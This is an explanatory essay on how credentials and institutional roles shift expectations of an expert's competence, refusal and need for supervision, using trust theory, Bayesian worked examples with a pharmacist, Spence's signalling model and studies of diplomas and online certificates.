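# How credentials and institutional roles change what people expect of an expert

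## What does a credential tell someone who has not seen the holder work?

A credential, such as a licence, degree or certificate, is an institution's formal statement that a person or system has met its standard. Credentials matter most when people have to rely on someone whose work they have never seen. Sociologists and social psychologists have studied this situation since the 1950s in research on status and trust.

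Suppose a patient wants to know whether she can take two medicines together. She asks the man next to her on the bus, and he says yes. She then asks a pharmacist she has never met, who also says yes. She has never seen either of them deal with such a question, but most people would act on the pharmacist's answer and not on the passenger's.

The difference is the pharmacist's licence. She is its *holder*, the licensing body that granted it is the *issuer*, and the patient, who sees the credential and forms expectations from it, is the *recipient*. An AI system can also be a holder or a recipient. The patient's *starting estimate* is what they expect of the pharmacist before seeing her do the task, and a credential resets it.

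### Three estimates from one licence

A credential most obviously changes how competent people expect its holder to be. A patient who asks a man on the bus about a drug interaction cannot tell whether he is an off-duty nurse or just guessing. She can assume that a pharmacist has completed a course of study and passed an examination that covered how drugs interact, so she thinks the pharmacist is much more likely to answer correctly.

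A credential also changes *expected refusal*, the recipient's estimate of how often the holder will decline a task that is improper or beyond the holder's ability. Strangers on buses tend to answer questions, if only to be polite. A pharmacist ought to admit when she cannot tell without the patient's kidney results, and she ought to refuse to hand over a prescription drug without a prescription. If the pharmacist would have declined in doubtful cases, her answer is some evidence that this case is not doubtful, whereas an answer from someone who never declines gives the patient no such evidence.

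*Supervision need* is how much checking of the holder's work is worth the effort. The patient would read the leaflets or ring her doctor after the bus ride, but probably won't bother after the pharmacy. Supervision need depends on competence and expected refusal, as well as the effort of checking and the harm a mistake could do. If one of the medicines is a blood thinner, she might sensibly read the leaflet no matter who answered.

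These estimates can differ for the same person. A gifted chemistry student may know more about the two drugs than the pharmacist does, yet answer any question he is asked. A nervous trainee may often be right to refuse a question and still be wrong when she does answer. A licence can shift all the estimates together because issuers commonly examine candidates, bind holders to rules of conduct and strike off some of those who break them.

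As a matter of probability, how much the patient should change her belief depends on her *trust in the issuer*, meaning how probable she thinks it is that the issuer's standard separates competent from incompetent candidates. If she believes that pharmacy licences are for sale, she should give the pharmacist's word little more weight than the stranger's. If she takes the medicines on the pharmacist's word, she *defers*, meaning she adopts an expert's judgment, wholly or in part, in place of her own.

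### Credentials, roles, reputations and track records

The pharmacist has a job as well as a licence. An *institutional role* is a position, such as ward nurse or judge, that carries duties and powers whoever holds it. A licence and a role usually go together, so they are easy to confuse. On holiday the pharmacist keeps her licence but has no duty to the people around her, and a shop assistant who steps behind the counter for a minute seems to a customer to have a role he doesn't have. The licence mainly concerns what the holder can do, while the role has more to do with what she must and must not do, and who else will look at her work.

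Reputation is what people say about the holder. It has no issuer or stated standard, and nobody can formally withdraw it. A track record is the holder's past results, which may include *task-specific evidence*, or observed performance by this holder on this kind of task. A pharmacist's twenty years behind a counter are not such evidence by themselves. The patient would need to know how the pharmacist's answers about drug combinations had turned out, and customers seldom know that.

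A white coat and a framed certificate also don't establish that the pharmacist has a licence at all. They make a *claimed* credential, one that the holder merely asserts. The credential is *verified* once someone has checked it with the issuer or through an identity check. The patient hardly ever does this herself. She assumes that the shop's owner checked the licence before hiring the pharmacist, and so relies on a check she has not seen. Verification establishes only that the issuer granted this licence to this person, so a genuine licence from a careless issuer is still weak evidence of competence.

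### Trust in a position

Writers on trust in positions often start with the sociologist Lynne Zucker's 1986 account of how people in an economy come to trust one another, which Möllering (2005) summarizes in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*. Zucker defines trust as a set of expectations shared by everyone in an exchange, and she distinguishes three types. Process-based trust comes from past or expected dealings with a particular person, known first-hand or by reputation. Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity, such as a shared family background or ethnicity. Institution-based trust comes from formal structures, and one of the signals she says can activate it is membership of a profession.

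The patient's trust in a chemist she has used for years would be process-based, and her trust in one who grew up in her village would be characteristic-based. Institution-based trust lets her trust a chemist in a strange city. Expectations that two people have built up between themselves are of no use outside their relationship, whereas those attached to a licence are fairly independent of time and place. Zucker studied the American economy between 1840 and 1920 and concluded that institutions had become more and more necessary as a source of trust.

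Scholars disagree about why institutions have this effect. On Möllering's reading of Zucker, an institution supplies common rules and meanings more than it acts as a third party ready to punish cheats. A patient and a pharmacist therefore both know what sort of conversation they are having and what each may ask of the other, and they take most of this for granted. Bachmann and Inkpen (2007), in *Trust and Institutions*, put more weight on risk. They define trust as a decision to rely on another party that could do one harm, and they compare institutions to an impersonal guarantor. Laws, codes of conduct and the professional societies that control entry to accountancy and law make behaviour easier to predict. Bachmann and Inkpen think sanctions work best when they stay in the background and both sides know of them only vaguely.

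The accounts differ on what would happen if the patient learned that no pharmacist had ever lost a licence for giving bad advice. Her trust should fall if it rested on sanctions, but might barely change if it rested on habit and shared understanding. Both works are theoretical, and neither offers a test that would decide between them.

Bachmann and Inkpen also disagree with Möllering about whether relying on an institution means trusting it. They define institution-based trust as trust in another party *with reference to* institutions, and expressly set aside trust in the institutions themselves. Möllering replies, in effect, that the two cannot be separated, because an institution becomes an object of trust as soon as someone relies on it. The pharmacy example supports his view, since a patient who has come to think the licensing body is corrupt cannot go on trusting strangers because they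 hold its licences. But his view raises the question of who vouches for the issuer, and who vouches for them in turn. Susan Shapiro, whom he discusses, described this as a spiral in which every new guardian of trust is another party to be trusted. Möllering answers that trust consists partly in accepting, at some point, the assurance one has and looking for no further safeguard.

Bachmann and Inkpen propose that institutions matter more the less two parties have dealt with each other, and more still when they are in a hurry. This conflicts with Lewicki and Bunker's earlier model, in which each side begins by calculating what the other stands to gain and only later comes to trust the other. Bachmann and Inkpen think this sequence describes places where institutions are weak. Where institutions are strong, they suggest, people can begin with institution-based trust, which requires little of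 the individual because everyone shares the work of maintaining the institutions, and can turn to closer knowledge of each other when more is at stake.

Temporary teams are the extreme case of having to judge an expert quickly. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, studied "swift trust" in groups that form for one job and then dissolve. Members cannot put off deciding whether to trust each other, so they have to use whatever information they have, which is largely each other's roles. Meyerson and colleagues suppose that people in these groups "deal with one another more as roles than as individuals" (quoted in Möllering). Expectations then become steadier and more standard, because they attach to tasks and specialities rather than personalities. An anaesthetist can therefore start work with a surgeon an hour after they first meet. Robert and colleagues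 (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, go further and argue that trust formed before any interaction is distinct from trust built through interaction, and develops by a different process.

This kind of reliance became known as role-based trust, a term used in *Trust and distrust in organizations* (1999), a review by Roderick Kramer, who also co-wrote the swift trust chapter. Knowing that someone occupies a role stands in for knowing that person's abilities and intentions. The recipient trusts the system that puts people into the role and holds them to its standards, much as airline passengers trust engineers they will never meet because they trust engineering. Different parts of that system support different expectations. Strict entry requirements and good training are reasons to expect competence. Accountability is a reason to expect the expert to refuse improper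 requests, and it reduces the recipient's need to check the work herself, since someone else is already doing some of the checking. A role with strict entry requirements but no accountability afterwards would justify expecting competence, but would give the recipient little reason to expect such refusals or to check less.

Role-based trust is also limited to what the role covers. According to Möllering, the sociologist Adam Seligman calls it "confidence" when a role determines what its occupant will do, and reserves "trust" for matters the role leaves open. The patient's question about two common medicines falls well within a pharmacist's role. If she asked whether to stop her treatment, she could rely much less on the role and would again have to judge the individual pharmacist.

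### Status and influence in groups

Expectation states theory, a research programme Joseph Berger began in 1958, seeks to explain how members of small groups working on a shared task come to treat some people as more capable than others. The encyclopedia entry *Expectation States Theory* defines the theory's central concept, the status characteristic, as any valued attribute that implies competence at a task. Some status characteristics are specific, like mechanical ability, while others are diffuse, which means that people attach expectations to them with no clear limit on the range of tasks. Level of education and rank in an organisation are usually diffuse. A pharmacist's licence is arguably both, since it certifies knowledge of medicines and also signals long schooling.

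Suppose the patient and the pharmacist now sit on the same tenants' committee, which has to choose a roofer, and neither knows anything about roofs. The theory predicts that the pharmacist will get more chances to speak, that the others will rate her suggestions more highly, and that they will give way to her more often when they disagree. The mechanism is a rule that researchers call the burden of proof. People carry a status difference over to a new task unless they believe it is irrelevant there, and the person of lower status has to demonstrate ability before anyone will assume it. The pharmacist can therefore have this advantage even if nobody actively believes that pharmacists understand roofs, as long as nobody has ruled it out.

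The link breaks if someone explicitly separates the task from the status, for instance by showing the committee that educated people judge roofers no better than anyone else. If members believe that people without degrees judge roofers better, the pharmacist defers to the members without degrees. When several status characteristics are relevant, people combine them. Each additional one that points the same way counts for less than it would alone, so a doctorate adds less if the holder already has a licence. One that contradicts the rest has more impact than one that agrees.

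The theory applies only when group members value the task, want to do it well, and are ready to accept one another's ideas if those ideas help. A patient who only wants to hear "yes" does not meet the last condition. The models describe people as if they made these calculations, but people don't need to make them consciously.

Much of the evidence comes from one standard experiment with two participants who cannot see each other or talk freely. The experimenter first tells each of them something about the other, such as rank or past scores. On each of a series of trials, the participant looks at visual stimuli, chooses between two answers, learns what the partner supposedly chose, and makes a final choice. The experimenter controls the reports of the partner's choices, and on most trials the partner appears to disagree. The partner's influence is measured by how often the participant switches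 to the partner's answer in those disagreements. Because the partner always answers and the participant cannot check who is right, the experiment measures expected competence but not refusal or supervision.

In the best-known early version of this experiment, Berger, Cohen and Zelditch tested 180 Air Force sergeants (*Status characteristics and social interaction*, 1972). The sergeants formed low expectations of themselves when their partner was a commissioned officer and high ones when their partner was an airman, who ranks below a sergeant. Rank is an awkward stand-in for a credential, though, because officers give orders and a sergeant may yield out of habit. Education carries no power to give orders, but Oldmeadow, Collett and Little cite a 1968 experiment by James Moore as evidence that it too brings influence over decisions, even when it has nothing to do with the task.

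The results of such experiments fit a simple line:

P(S) = m + q(e_p − e_o)

Here P(S) is the probability that the participant stays with the first answer, e_p is the participant's expectation for self, and e_o is the expectation for the partner. m is the resistance to influence when the two expectations are equal, and q is how strongly a difference in expectations changes it. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, collected both values for 28 studies. For the sergeants, m was 0.79 and q was 0.060. For Moore's 85 participants, m was 0.65 and q was 0.056. The values of q are nearly equal, which is some reason to think that the habit of obeying officers does not explain the sergeants' behaviour. Both are also small. A difference of one whole unit is large, because the model keeps each expectation between −1 and 1, yet it changed the outcome of only about six disagreements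 in a hundred in both studies. Most participants usually kept their own answers, whoever the partner was.

Other studies found steeper slopes, up to 0.22, and one found almost none, at 0.005. Part of this variation comes from the apparatus. In the 24 studies that Thye and Kalkhoff could analyse fully, q was higher when participants met over closed-circuit television than in the basic version, and lower in a computerised version. Studies that excluded more participants, often people who suspected the set-up or did not care about the task, reported less baseline resistance, but exclusions made no difference to q. A good deal of variation remained unexplained after these adjustments, so the size of the effect in any one laboratory is a poor guide to its size at a pharmacy counter. All 28 estimates of q are above zero, so the direction of the effect is more consistent than its size.

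## How far should a rational person move on seeing a credential?

In the laboratory studies, a partner's status moved people's answers in a consistent direction, but mostly only slightly. Whether they moved too little depends on how much the status should have mattered. Probability theory can answer that, given a few numbers about the candidates for a credential and its issuers. The numbers in the example below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

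### From pass rates to a starting estimate

Suppose 30% of the people who apply for a pharmacy licence are competent to answer questions about drug combinations. A patient who knows only that the person behind the counter once applied would start by estimating a 30% chance that the person is competent. Now suppose a sound licensing body passes 90% of the competent applicants and 10% of the others.

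Out of 1,000 candidates, 300 are competent, and 270 of those pass. Of the 700 who are not competent, 70 pass. Competent people therefore hold 270 of the 340 licences, so seeing a licence raises the patient's estimate that its holder is competent from 0.30 to 270/340, or about 0.79. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, is just this kind of count.

A worthless issuer passes competent and incompetent candidates at the same rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates are competent and the issuer passes half of each group. It licenses 150 competent people and 350 others, so 30% of licence holders are competent, the same share as among all candidates. Seeing the licence should not change a rational person's estimate of competence, even though half the candidates fail. An issuer could produce a high failure rate by tossing coins, so a high failure rate does not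 prove that an examination is good.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds, meaning the chance that the holder is competent divided by the chance that she isn't. A credential multiplies these odds by the pass rate of competent candidates divided by that of incompetent ones. For the sound issuer, this ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the odds go from 3:7 to 27:7. An issuer that wants its licence to mean more should mostly try to pass fewer incompetent candidates. Halving their pass rate to 5% would raise the estimated chance of competence from 0.79 to 0.89, whereas passing every competent candidate instead of 90% would raise it only to 0.81. If only 5% of candidates were competent to begin with, a licence from the sound issuer, with its original pass rates, would leave the estimate at 0.32.

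### Adding trust in the issuer

The patient seldom knows which kind of issuer she is dealing with. Let t be her trust in the issuer, the probability that it is the sound one. A competent candidate then gets the licence with probability

0.9t + 0.5(1 − t)

and any other candidate gets it with probability

0.1t + 0.5(1 − t).

Weighting these by the 30% and 70% of candidates they apply to gives

P(competent | credential) = 0.3[0.9t + 0.5(1 − t)] / {0.3[0.9t + 0.5(1 − t)] + 0.7[0.1t + 0.5(1 − t)]}

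At t = 0.5, the two pass rates are 0.70 and 0.30. Multiplying them by the shares gives 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 and 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, so the estimate is 0.21/0.42 = 0.50. At t = 0.2, the products are 0.174 and 0.294, and the estimate is 0.37. At t = 0.9, the products are 0.258 and 0.098, and the estimate is 0.72.

At t = 0.5, the estimate is below 0.55, the midpoint between 0.30 and 0.79, because the worthless issuer grants 500 licences per 1,000 candidates and the sound issuer grants only 340. This person's licence is therefore slight evidence that the issuer is the worthless one, and the patient's trust should fall from 0.50 to 0.40. As a result, small doubts about a good issuer lower the estimate sharply. When trust drops from 1 to 0.9, the estimate falls by about 0.07, which is as much as it gains when trust rises from 0 to 0.2.

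Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, derived this formula for a different purpose. They asked how scientists can confirm a hypothesis with an instrument that may be broken. In their model the instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability a, whatever the facts. If h is the prior probability of the hypothesis, r the probability that the instrument is reliable, and p and q the probabilities that the thing tested for is present when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, then

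P(hypothesis | positive report) = h[pr + a(1 − r)] / {[hp + (1 − h)q]r + a(1 − r)}

This formula becomes the licence formula when h = 0.3, p = 0.9, q = 0.1, a = 0.5 and r = t. The hypothesis is that the holder is competent, and the issuer is the instrument that tests whether she meets the standard.

In the general version, the estimate depends heavily on how freely the worthless issuer grants licences. If it sells one to everyone who asks (a = 1), the estimate at t = 0.5 drops from 0.50 to 0.43. If it licenses only one candidate in ten, chosen at random, the estimate is 0.68, because few of the licences in circulation would come from it.

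Bovens and Hartmann also compared a second report from the same instrument with one from a new, independent instrument, and showed that either can add confirmation. With the numbers used here and t = 0.5, a second certificate from the same issuer for the same standard raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.58, only because it makes the issuer more likely to be sound. A certificate from a different issuer whom the patient trusts equally raises it to 0.66. No number of certificates for this standard can raise the estimate above 0.79, because a candidate who certainly meets the standard still has only a 79% chance of being competent. To raise it further, the patient needs to see a credential that tests something else or some of the candidate's work.

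In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, a source can be no worse than a randomiser. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, compare this model with one by Olsson and Angere in which a source can be anti-reliable, meaning that its claims are evidence for the opposite. A credential can likewise be evidence of incompetence. If an issuer passed 30% of competent candidates and 60% of incompetent ones, perhaps because the competent ones refused to pay a bribe, its licence should lower the patient's estimate of the probability that the holder is competent from 0.30 to 0.18.

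In both models, the recipient revises her opinion of the source as well as the claim. Collins and colleagues tested this with short texts. In one, a clinical nurse specialist recommends either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Readers adjusted their belief in a source's reliability according to how expected the claim was, and gave more weight to claims from sources they thought reliable. A pharmacist who says something startling should likewise lose some of the credibility her licence gave her, but a patient who applies this rule too freely will trust only pharmacists who agree with him.

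### Watching the holder work

Task-specific evidence enters the calculation the same way a credential does. Suppose competent people answer 95% of questions correctly and the others answer 60% correctly, because many questions are easy.

A failure is then eight times as likely from an incompetent person (40%) as from a competent one (5%), and it divides the odds of competence by 8. The holder of a sound issuer's licence goes from 27:7 to about 0.48:1, and the estimate falls from 0.79 to about 0.33. One observed mistake has almost cancelled the licence, which had multiplied the odds by 9. (It should also dent trust in the issuer whenever that trust was incomplete.)

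A success changes the odds much less, multiplying them by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, so it takes five successes in a row to match a sound licence. Ten in a row multiply the odds by about 99, which raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.98 for someone without a licence and from 0.79 to 0.997 for someone with a sound one. Those ten successes shrink the difference a sound licence makes from 49 percentage points to about two.

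How quickly work replaces the credential as evidence depends on how hard the work is. If competent people still got 95% of questions right but incompetent people got only 20%, each success would multiply the odds of competence by 4.75, and two would outweigh the licence. A failure would divide the odds by 16 instead of 8. A long record of routine tasks may therefore be weaker evidence about a holder's competence than two difficult cases. On a task that both groups fail about equally often, a failure is mostly bad luck and only weak evidence of incompetence.

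The patient mostly cares about whether this answer is wrong. If c is her estimate that the holder is competent, the chance of an error is

0.05c + 0.40(1 − c) = 0.40 − 0.35c

Without a credential, c is 0.30 and the chance of error is 0.015 + 0.28 = 0.295. A credential from an issuer she trusts at t = 0.5 raises c to 0.50 and lowers the chance of error to 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.225. If the issuer is sound, a credential raises c to 0.794 and lowers the chance of error to 0.040 + 0.082 = 0.122.

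| What the patient knows | Estimate of competence before any work | After one failure | After ten successes | Chance of error on the first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.295 |
| Credential, t = 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.270 |
| Credential, t = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.225 |
| Credential, t = 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.146 |
| Credential, sound issuer | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.997 | 0.122 |

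The last column changes less than the first. A sound licence multiplies the odds of competence by nine but cuts errors by only a little more than half. One answer in eight is still wrong, which may be too many to leave unchecked if one of the medicines is a blood thinner. No credential can bring the chance of error below 0.05 in this example, because competent people also make mistakes.

### From a competent expert to a believable claim

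If the patient had no idea beforehand whether the two medicines were safe together, and a wrong answer is equally likely whether they are safe or not, she should give the unlicensed man's answer a 0.705 probability of being right and the pharmacist's 0.878. These figures assume that both people tell her what they think, but a second group of models doesn't make that assumption.

Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, built a Bayesian network for arguments of the form "an expert says so". The network centres on the source's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was after an appeal to an expert, and their ratings were broadly consistent with the model. Madsen, a member of the same group, wrote out the calculation in *Trump supported it?!* (2016). The recipient first assumes the claim is true, estimates how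 likely each of four kinds of source (expert or not, trustworthy or not) would be to make it, and weights the estimates by how probable each kind is. The recipient then does the same assuming the claim is false, and uses Bayes' rule to update their belief in the claim from the two results.

The separation matters because a licence examination mainly tests expertise. If there is a 10% chance that the licensed pharmacist will say the opposite of what she believes, her answer is right with probability 0.80 instead of 0.88. If the chance of deceit rises above about 23%, the patient would do better to ask an honest stranger. Licensing bodies therefore protect the value of their examinations when they enforce rules of conduct.

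Madsen also distinguishes epistemic authority, which comes from superior knowledge of a field, from administrative authority, which someone has granted. His examples are a judge on matters of law and a police officer. Only epistemic authority counts as expertise in the formula. An institutional role that gives its occupant power without requiring knowledge should not change the recipient's estimate of the occupant's competence.

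To test the model without fitting it to the results, Madsen asked 252 Americans in 2015 how expert and trustworthy they thought five presidential candidates were, and how likely each kind of source would be to support a good or a bad policy. He used their answers to predict how far a candidate's support or attack would change their opinion of an unnamed policy. The predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in average beliefs, but only 46% of the variation in individual beliefs when the candidate supported the policy and 32% when the candidate attacked it. Part of this gap is noise, because some participants answered 50 to every probability question or seemed to have misread the scale.

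On average, participants thought a trustworthy expert would support a good policy 80% of the time and a bad one 23% of the time. For a trustworthy non-expert, the figures were 58% and 42%. If someone has no opinion on a policy, support from a trustworthy expert should therefore raise their belief in it from 0.50 to about 0.78, and support from a trustworthy non-expert to only 0.58. Participants expected untrustworthy sources to support bad policies more often than good ones, which Olsson and Angere call anti-reliability. But they thought this tendency was stronger in non-experts (18% for good policies, 71% for bad) than in experts (35% and 60%). This is odd, because someone who doesn't know which policies are good should find it harder to pick the bad ones on purpose. Perhaps incompetence and dishonesty are less separate in people's minds than they are in the model.

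A source can also be honest, competent and slanted. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) proposes a network in which an impartial expert's claims follow the truth, an impartial non-expert's are random, and a fully biased source always says whatever suits its side, however much it knows. In the first study, 145 British participants read dialogues in which the source was either a construction worker or the head of a policy research institute, with or without a party allegiance. The model's average prediction never differed from the participants' average answer by more than 0.10. The policies and the country were fictional, which kept participants' own loyalties from affecting their answers, so the fit may be worse where people care about the outcome.

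Suppose there is an even chance that her employer's sales targets make the pharmacist say yes to every customer. The probability that a yes is right then falls from 0.88 to 0.63. A no is still right with probability 0.88, because only an unbiased pharmacist would give it. The licence is equally good evidence of her knowledge in both cases, but the patient should be much readier to act on her advice when it loses her a sale.

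### Spence's model: a signal that teaches nothing

The pass rates of 90% and 10% still need an explanation. One possibility is that the issuer examines candidates well. The economist Michael Spence offered another, in which candidates sort themselves by choosing whether to seek the credential, and the training need not make anyone more competent.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is before hiring. The employer sees fixed attributes, which Spence calls indices, and alterable ones, which he calls signals. Education is a signal because applicants can get more of it by spending money, time and effort. A signal can distinguish applicants only if the more productive ones need less money, time or effort to acquire it. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

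His numerical example has two groups. Members of one are worth 1 to the employer and pay y for y units of education. Members of the other are worth 2 and pay only y/2 for the same amount. Education does not change what anyone is worth. The employer believes that people with at least y* units are worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and sets wages to match.

A less productive applicant can stay uneducated and earn 1, or study up to y* and keep 2 − y*. He stays uneducated if y* is more than 1. A more productive applicant compares 1 with 2 − y*/2, and studies if y* is less than 2. So for any requirement between 1 and 2, all the more productive applicants and no others get the education. The employer's belief is correct every time, so the employer has no reason to change it. In the pharmacy example's terms, the pass rates are 100% and 0%, and a credential raises the estimate from 0.30 to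 1, even though the holders learned nothing useful by studying.

Whether a pharmacist became competent through her degree or would have been competent without it doesn't matter to a patient choosing whom to ask, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to pay for more degrees. Spence's example also shows that a perfectly informative credential can be wasteful. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts people no better and only costs the holders more. If 30% of applicants are in the productive group and nobody signals, everyone earns the average of 1.3. With signalling, the productive group does better than that only if y* is below 1.4. Above that level, both groups would be better off without the credential, yet no individual gains by giving it up.

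The same model has stable outcomes in which the credential conveys no information. Suppose the employer is certain that people without the education are worth 1, and thinks people with it are worth 1.3, the average for all applicants. As long as the required amount of education, y*, is below 0.3, everyone finds it worth getting, so the employer never meets an uneducated applicant who might prove the belief wrong. The survival of a job requirement is therefore not evidence that employers learn anything from it.

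Even when the cost condition holds, education may not be an informative signal. If people could get only one or three units of education, one unit would not deter the less productive group, and three would not be worthwhile for the more productive group. Spence adds that costs may vary with one kind of ability and not another, so a degree can be informative for some jobs but not others. Education can also raise productivity so much that everybody gets it, in which case it no longer helps employers tell people apart.

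The cost condition can also fail after holding for years. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal with their bid. A proposal isn't a credential, because no one issues it, but tailoring one to the job took effort, as sending Spence's signals does. Before large language models, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a $26 lower bid, and more tailored proposals predicted that the worker would complete the job. After the models became widely used, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion among the workers they hired.

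Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market without a written signal, and employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures rest on more assumptions than the rest. They inferred ability from workers' bids and effort by assuming that effort is easier for abler workers, so the simulation assumes Spence's condition held in the earlier period and does not test it. The change in what proposals predicted is more direct evidence. It suggests that a credential earned through unsupervised written work could lose its value in the same way, even if the issuer remained just as strict and honest.

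### Graded skill, the wrong test and candidates who choose

The pass and success rates in the worked example are assumptions, and for a real profession someone would have to measure them. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) argues for basing models of expert opinion on studies of what makes experts reliable. But more accurate rates would not fix three simplifications in the model's structure.

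The example has only two levels of skill, but real skill varies continuously. A licence therefore does not distinguish the best candidate of the year from one who barely passed. The example also makes a good record look more conclusive than it is. Ten successes in a row raised the probability that the unlicensed man was competent to 0.98 because the only alternative to a 95% success rate was a 60% one. Someone who succeeds 74% of the time would still manage ten in a row about once in twenty attempts. A patient who allows for intermediate levels of skill should be slower to conclude that the man is as good as a competent pharmacist, and should lose less confidence in him after a single failure.

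The examination may test something other than the task. Suppose the 30% are competent at written questions about drugs, but the patient wants someone who can advise her at a counter when she has forgotten half of what she takes. If 65% of people who are good at the written questions can do this, and 15% of the others can, the overall share is still 30%. A sound licence now raises her estimate to 0.55, not 0.79. The issuer has done nothing wrong, and trusting it completely would not fix the mismatch. To the patient, this looks much like a doubtful issuer, but the remedy is a different examination rather than an audit.

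Finally, candidates decide whether to apply, where, and how often. The sound issuer's 10% is the chance that an incompetent candidate passes on one attempt. If candidates can sit the examination up to five times and luck alone decides which of the incompetent ones pass, 41% of them will eventually pass, along with practically all of the competent ones. The licence then supports an estimate of 0.51, even though the examination and pass mark haven't changed. An issuer that reports its pass rate per sitting can therefore look much stricter than it is.

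The licence formula is less accurate still when candidates choose between issuers. Like Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, it assumes that the reliability of the instrument is independent of the truth of the hypothesis. This assumption fails if people rejected by a sound issuer then apply to a lax one. Of the 660 candidates who fail the sound examination at the first attempt, only 30, or 4.5%, are competent. If these are the people who apply to the worthless issuer, the patient should put the probability that a holder of its licence is competent at 0.045, far below the 0.30 for a person about whom the patient knows nothing.

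Self-selection also changes what the lack of a credential means. The unlicensed man in the example starts at 0.30 only because the patient does not know whether he passed, failed or never finished his application. If she learns that he sat the sound examination and failed, he too drops to 0.045. The lack of a licence is almost as bad a sign as a known failure in a trade where nearly every competent person gets one, but it means very little where many skilled people never apply.

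## How far do people move when only the credential changes?

To measure how strongly people respond to a credential, researchers have to change only the credential and keep the person or the work the same. Comparing licensed with unlicensed pharmacists wouldn't do this, because the licensed ones usually know more as well. Some studies compare students who scored just above a pass mark and received a diploma with students who scored just below it and did not. Others are experiments in which some people see a manuscript, message or product with a credential and others see the same one without it. Nearly all of these studies measure expected competence, or something that should follow from it, such as a new job or belief in a claim. They don't measure whether people expect the expert to refuse requests or to need supervision.

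### Diplomas and online certificates

American workers with a high school diploma earn more than workers without one, but that could be because they learned more at school or because employers respond to the diploma. In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) separated the two explanations using exit exams, the standardised tests that students in some states must pass to graduate. A student who just misses the pass mark has almost the same skills as one who just reaches it, but only the second gets the diploma. The diploma itself cannot make anyone more productive, so any difference in their later pay must be employers' response to it.

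An employer who knows only whether applicants have a diploma can't tell that one barely passed and another missed by one mark, and so should treat the first as an average graduate and the second as an average non-graduate. If employers relied on the diploma alone, pay would jump at the pass mark by the whole difference in productivity between average graduates and average non-graduates, even though the two students at the mark are equally able.

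In a working paper, Martorell and Clark (2010) linked school records to earnings records in Florida and Texas and estimated that the diploma had little effect on pay. They could rule out a premium above 8% in either state, and above 5 or 6% when they combined the two. Those limits are below the raw pay difference between workers with and without a diploma, and below earlier estimates that adjusted for other differences between the groups. The results don't rule out a premium of 3 or 4%, which would matter to a worker who received it every year.

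The main weakness is that the students near the passing mark are unusual. Clark and Martorell focused on students who took the exam at the end of twelfth grade, the last year of high school, after failing it at least once (Clark 2010, *School qualifications*). Many of them may have gone into jobs where nobody asks about diplomas. Clark concludes that the diploma is only a weak signal of productivity. But employers would also pay no premium for an informative diploma if they never looked at it, or if they could learn the same thing from an interview and a few weeks of work.

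Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*, found that a less prestigious credential did make a difference. They worked with the online course company Coursera and studied about 880,000 people who had earned a certificate in business, computing or data science between September 2022 and March 2023. All of them came from developing countries or had no college degree. A randomly chosen half received prompts to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile and could do so in two clicks. The other half got no prompts and had to copy a link by hand. Everyone had finished a course, so the two halves did not differ in what they had learned.

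Eight to twelve months later, Athey and Palikot collected the LinkedIn profiles of 36,946 learners who had given Coursera their profile address. Of those who got no prompts, 17.3% reported a new job. The prompts raised that figure by 1.0 percentage point, or about 6%, although the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9 points. The certificates were meant to lead to jobs in technology or management, and the prompts raised the share of learners reporting a new job in those fields by 1.2 points, from 12.7%.

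The prompts raised the share of learners who displayed the certificate by only 2.8 points. If the prompts helped people find jobs only by getting them to display it, the effect of displaying it must have been much larger than one point. On that assumption, Athey and Palikot estimate that, among the people the prompts persuaded, displaying the certificate raised the chance of a new job by 24 points and of a job in technology or management by 36 points. The uncertainty range for the first estimate is about zero to 50 points.

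Even allowing for that range, 36 points is hard to believe. A certificate, usually for a single course, would raise someone's chance from the average of about 13% to nearly 50%. The prompts probably also worked in some other way. The first one began by asking learners whether they wanted to boost their career, which may have led some of them to look for work whether or not they displayed a certificate. Athey and Palikot checked whether the prompts had merely made people tidy up their profiles. The profiles in the two halves were almost equally long, at 1,362 and 1,356 characters, and the prompts still seemed to help when the researchers counted only jobs that began at least four months later. Neither check rules out the possibility that the prompts made people look harder for work. The jobs are also self-reported and include new positions with the same employer.

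The benefit was clearest for the third of learners whose background gave them the poorest prospects. The prompts raised their chance of a new job by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for the third with the best prospects, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

The certificate's 6% effect on finding a job is compatible with the diploma's effect of under 5% on pay, because employers hire people before seeing their work, whereas the diploma study followed pay for years afterwards. In the worked example, ten observed successes nearly erased the advantage of a sound licence, and an employer sees far more than ten pieces of work in a year. Other hiring experiments also found effects. Carranza and colleagues (2020), cited by Athey and Palikot, found that skill certificates brought job seekers more callbacks from firms.

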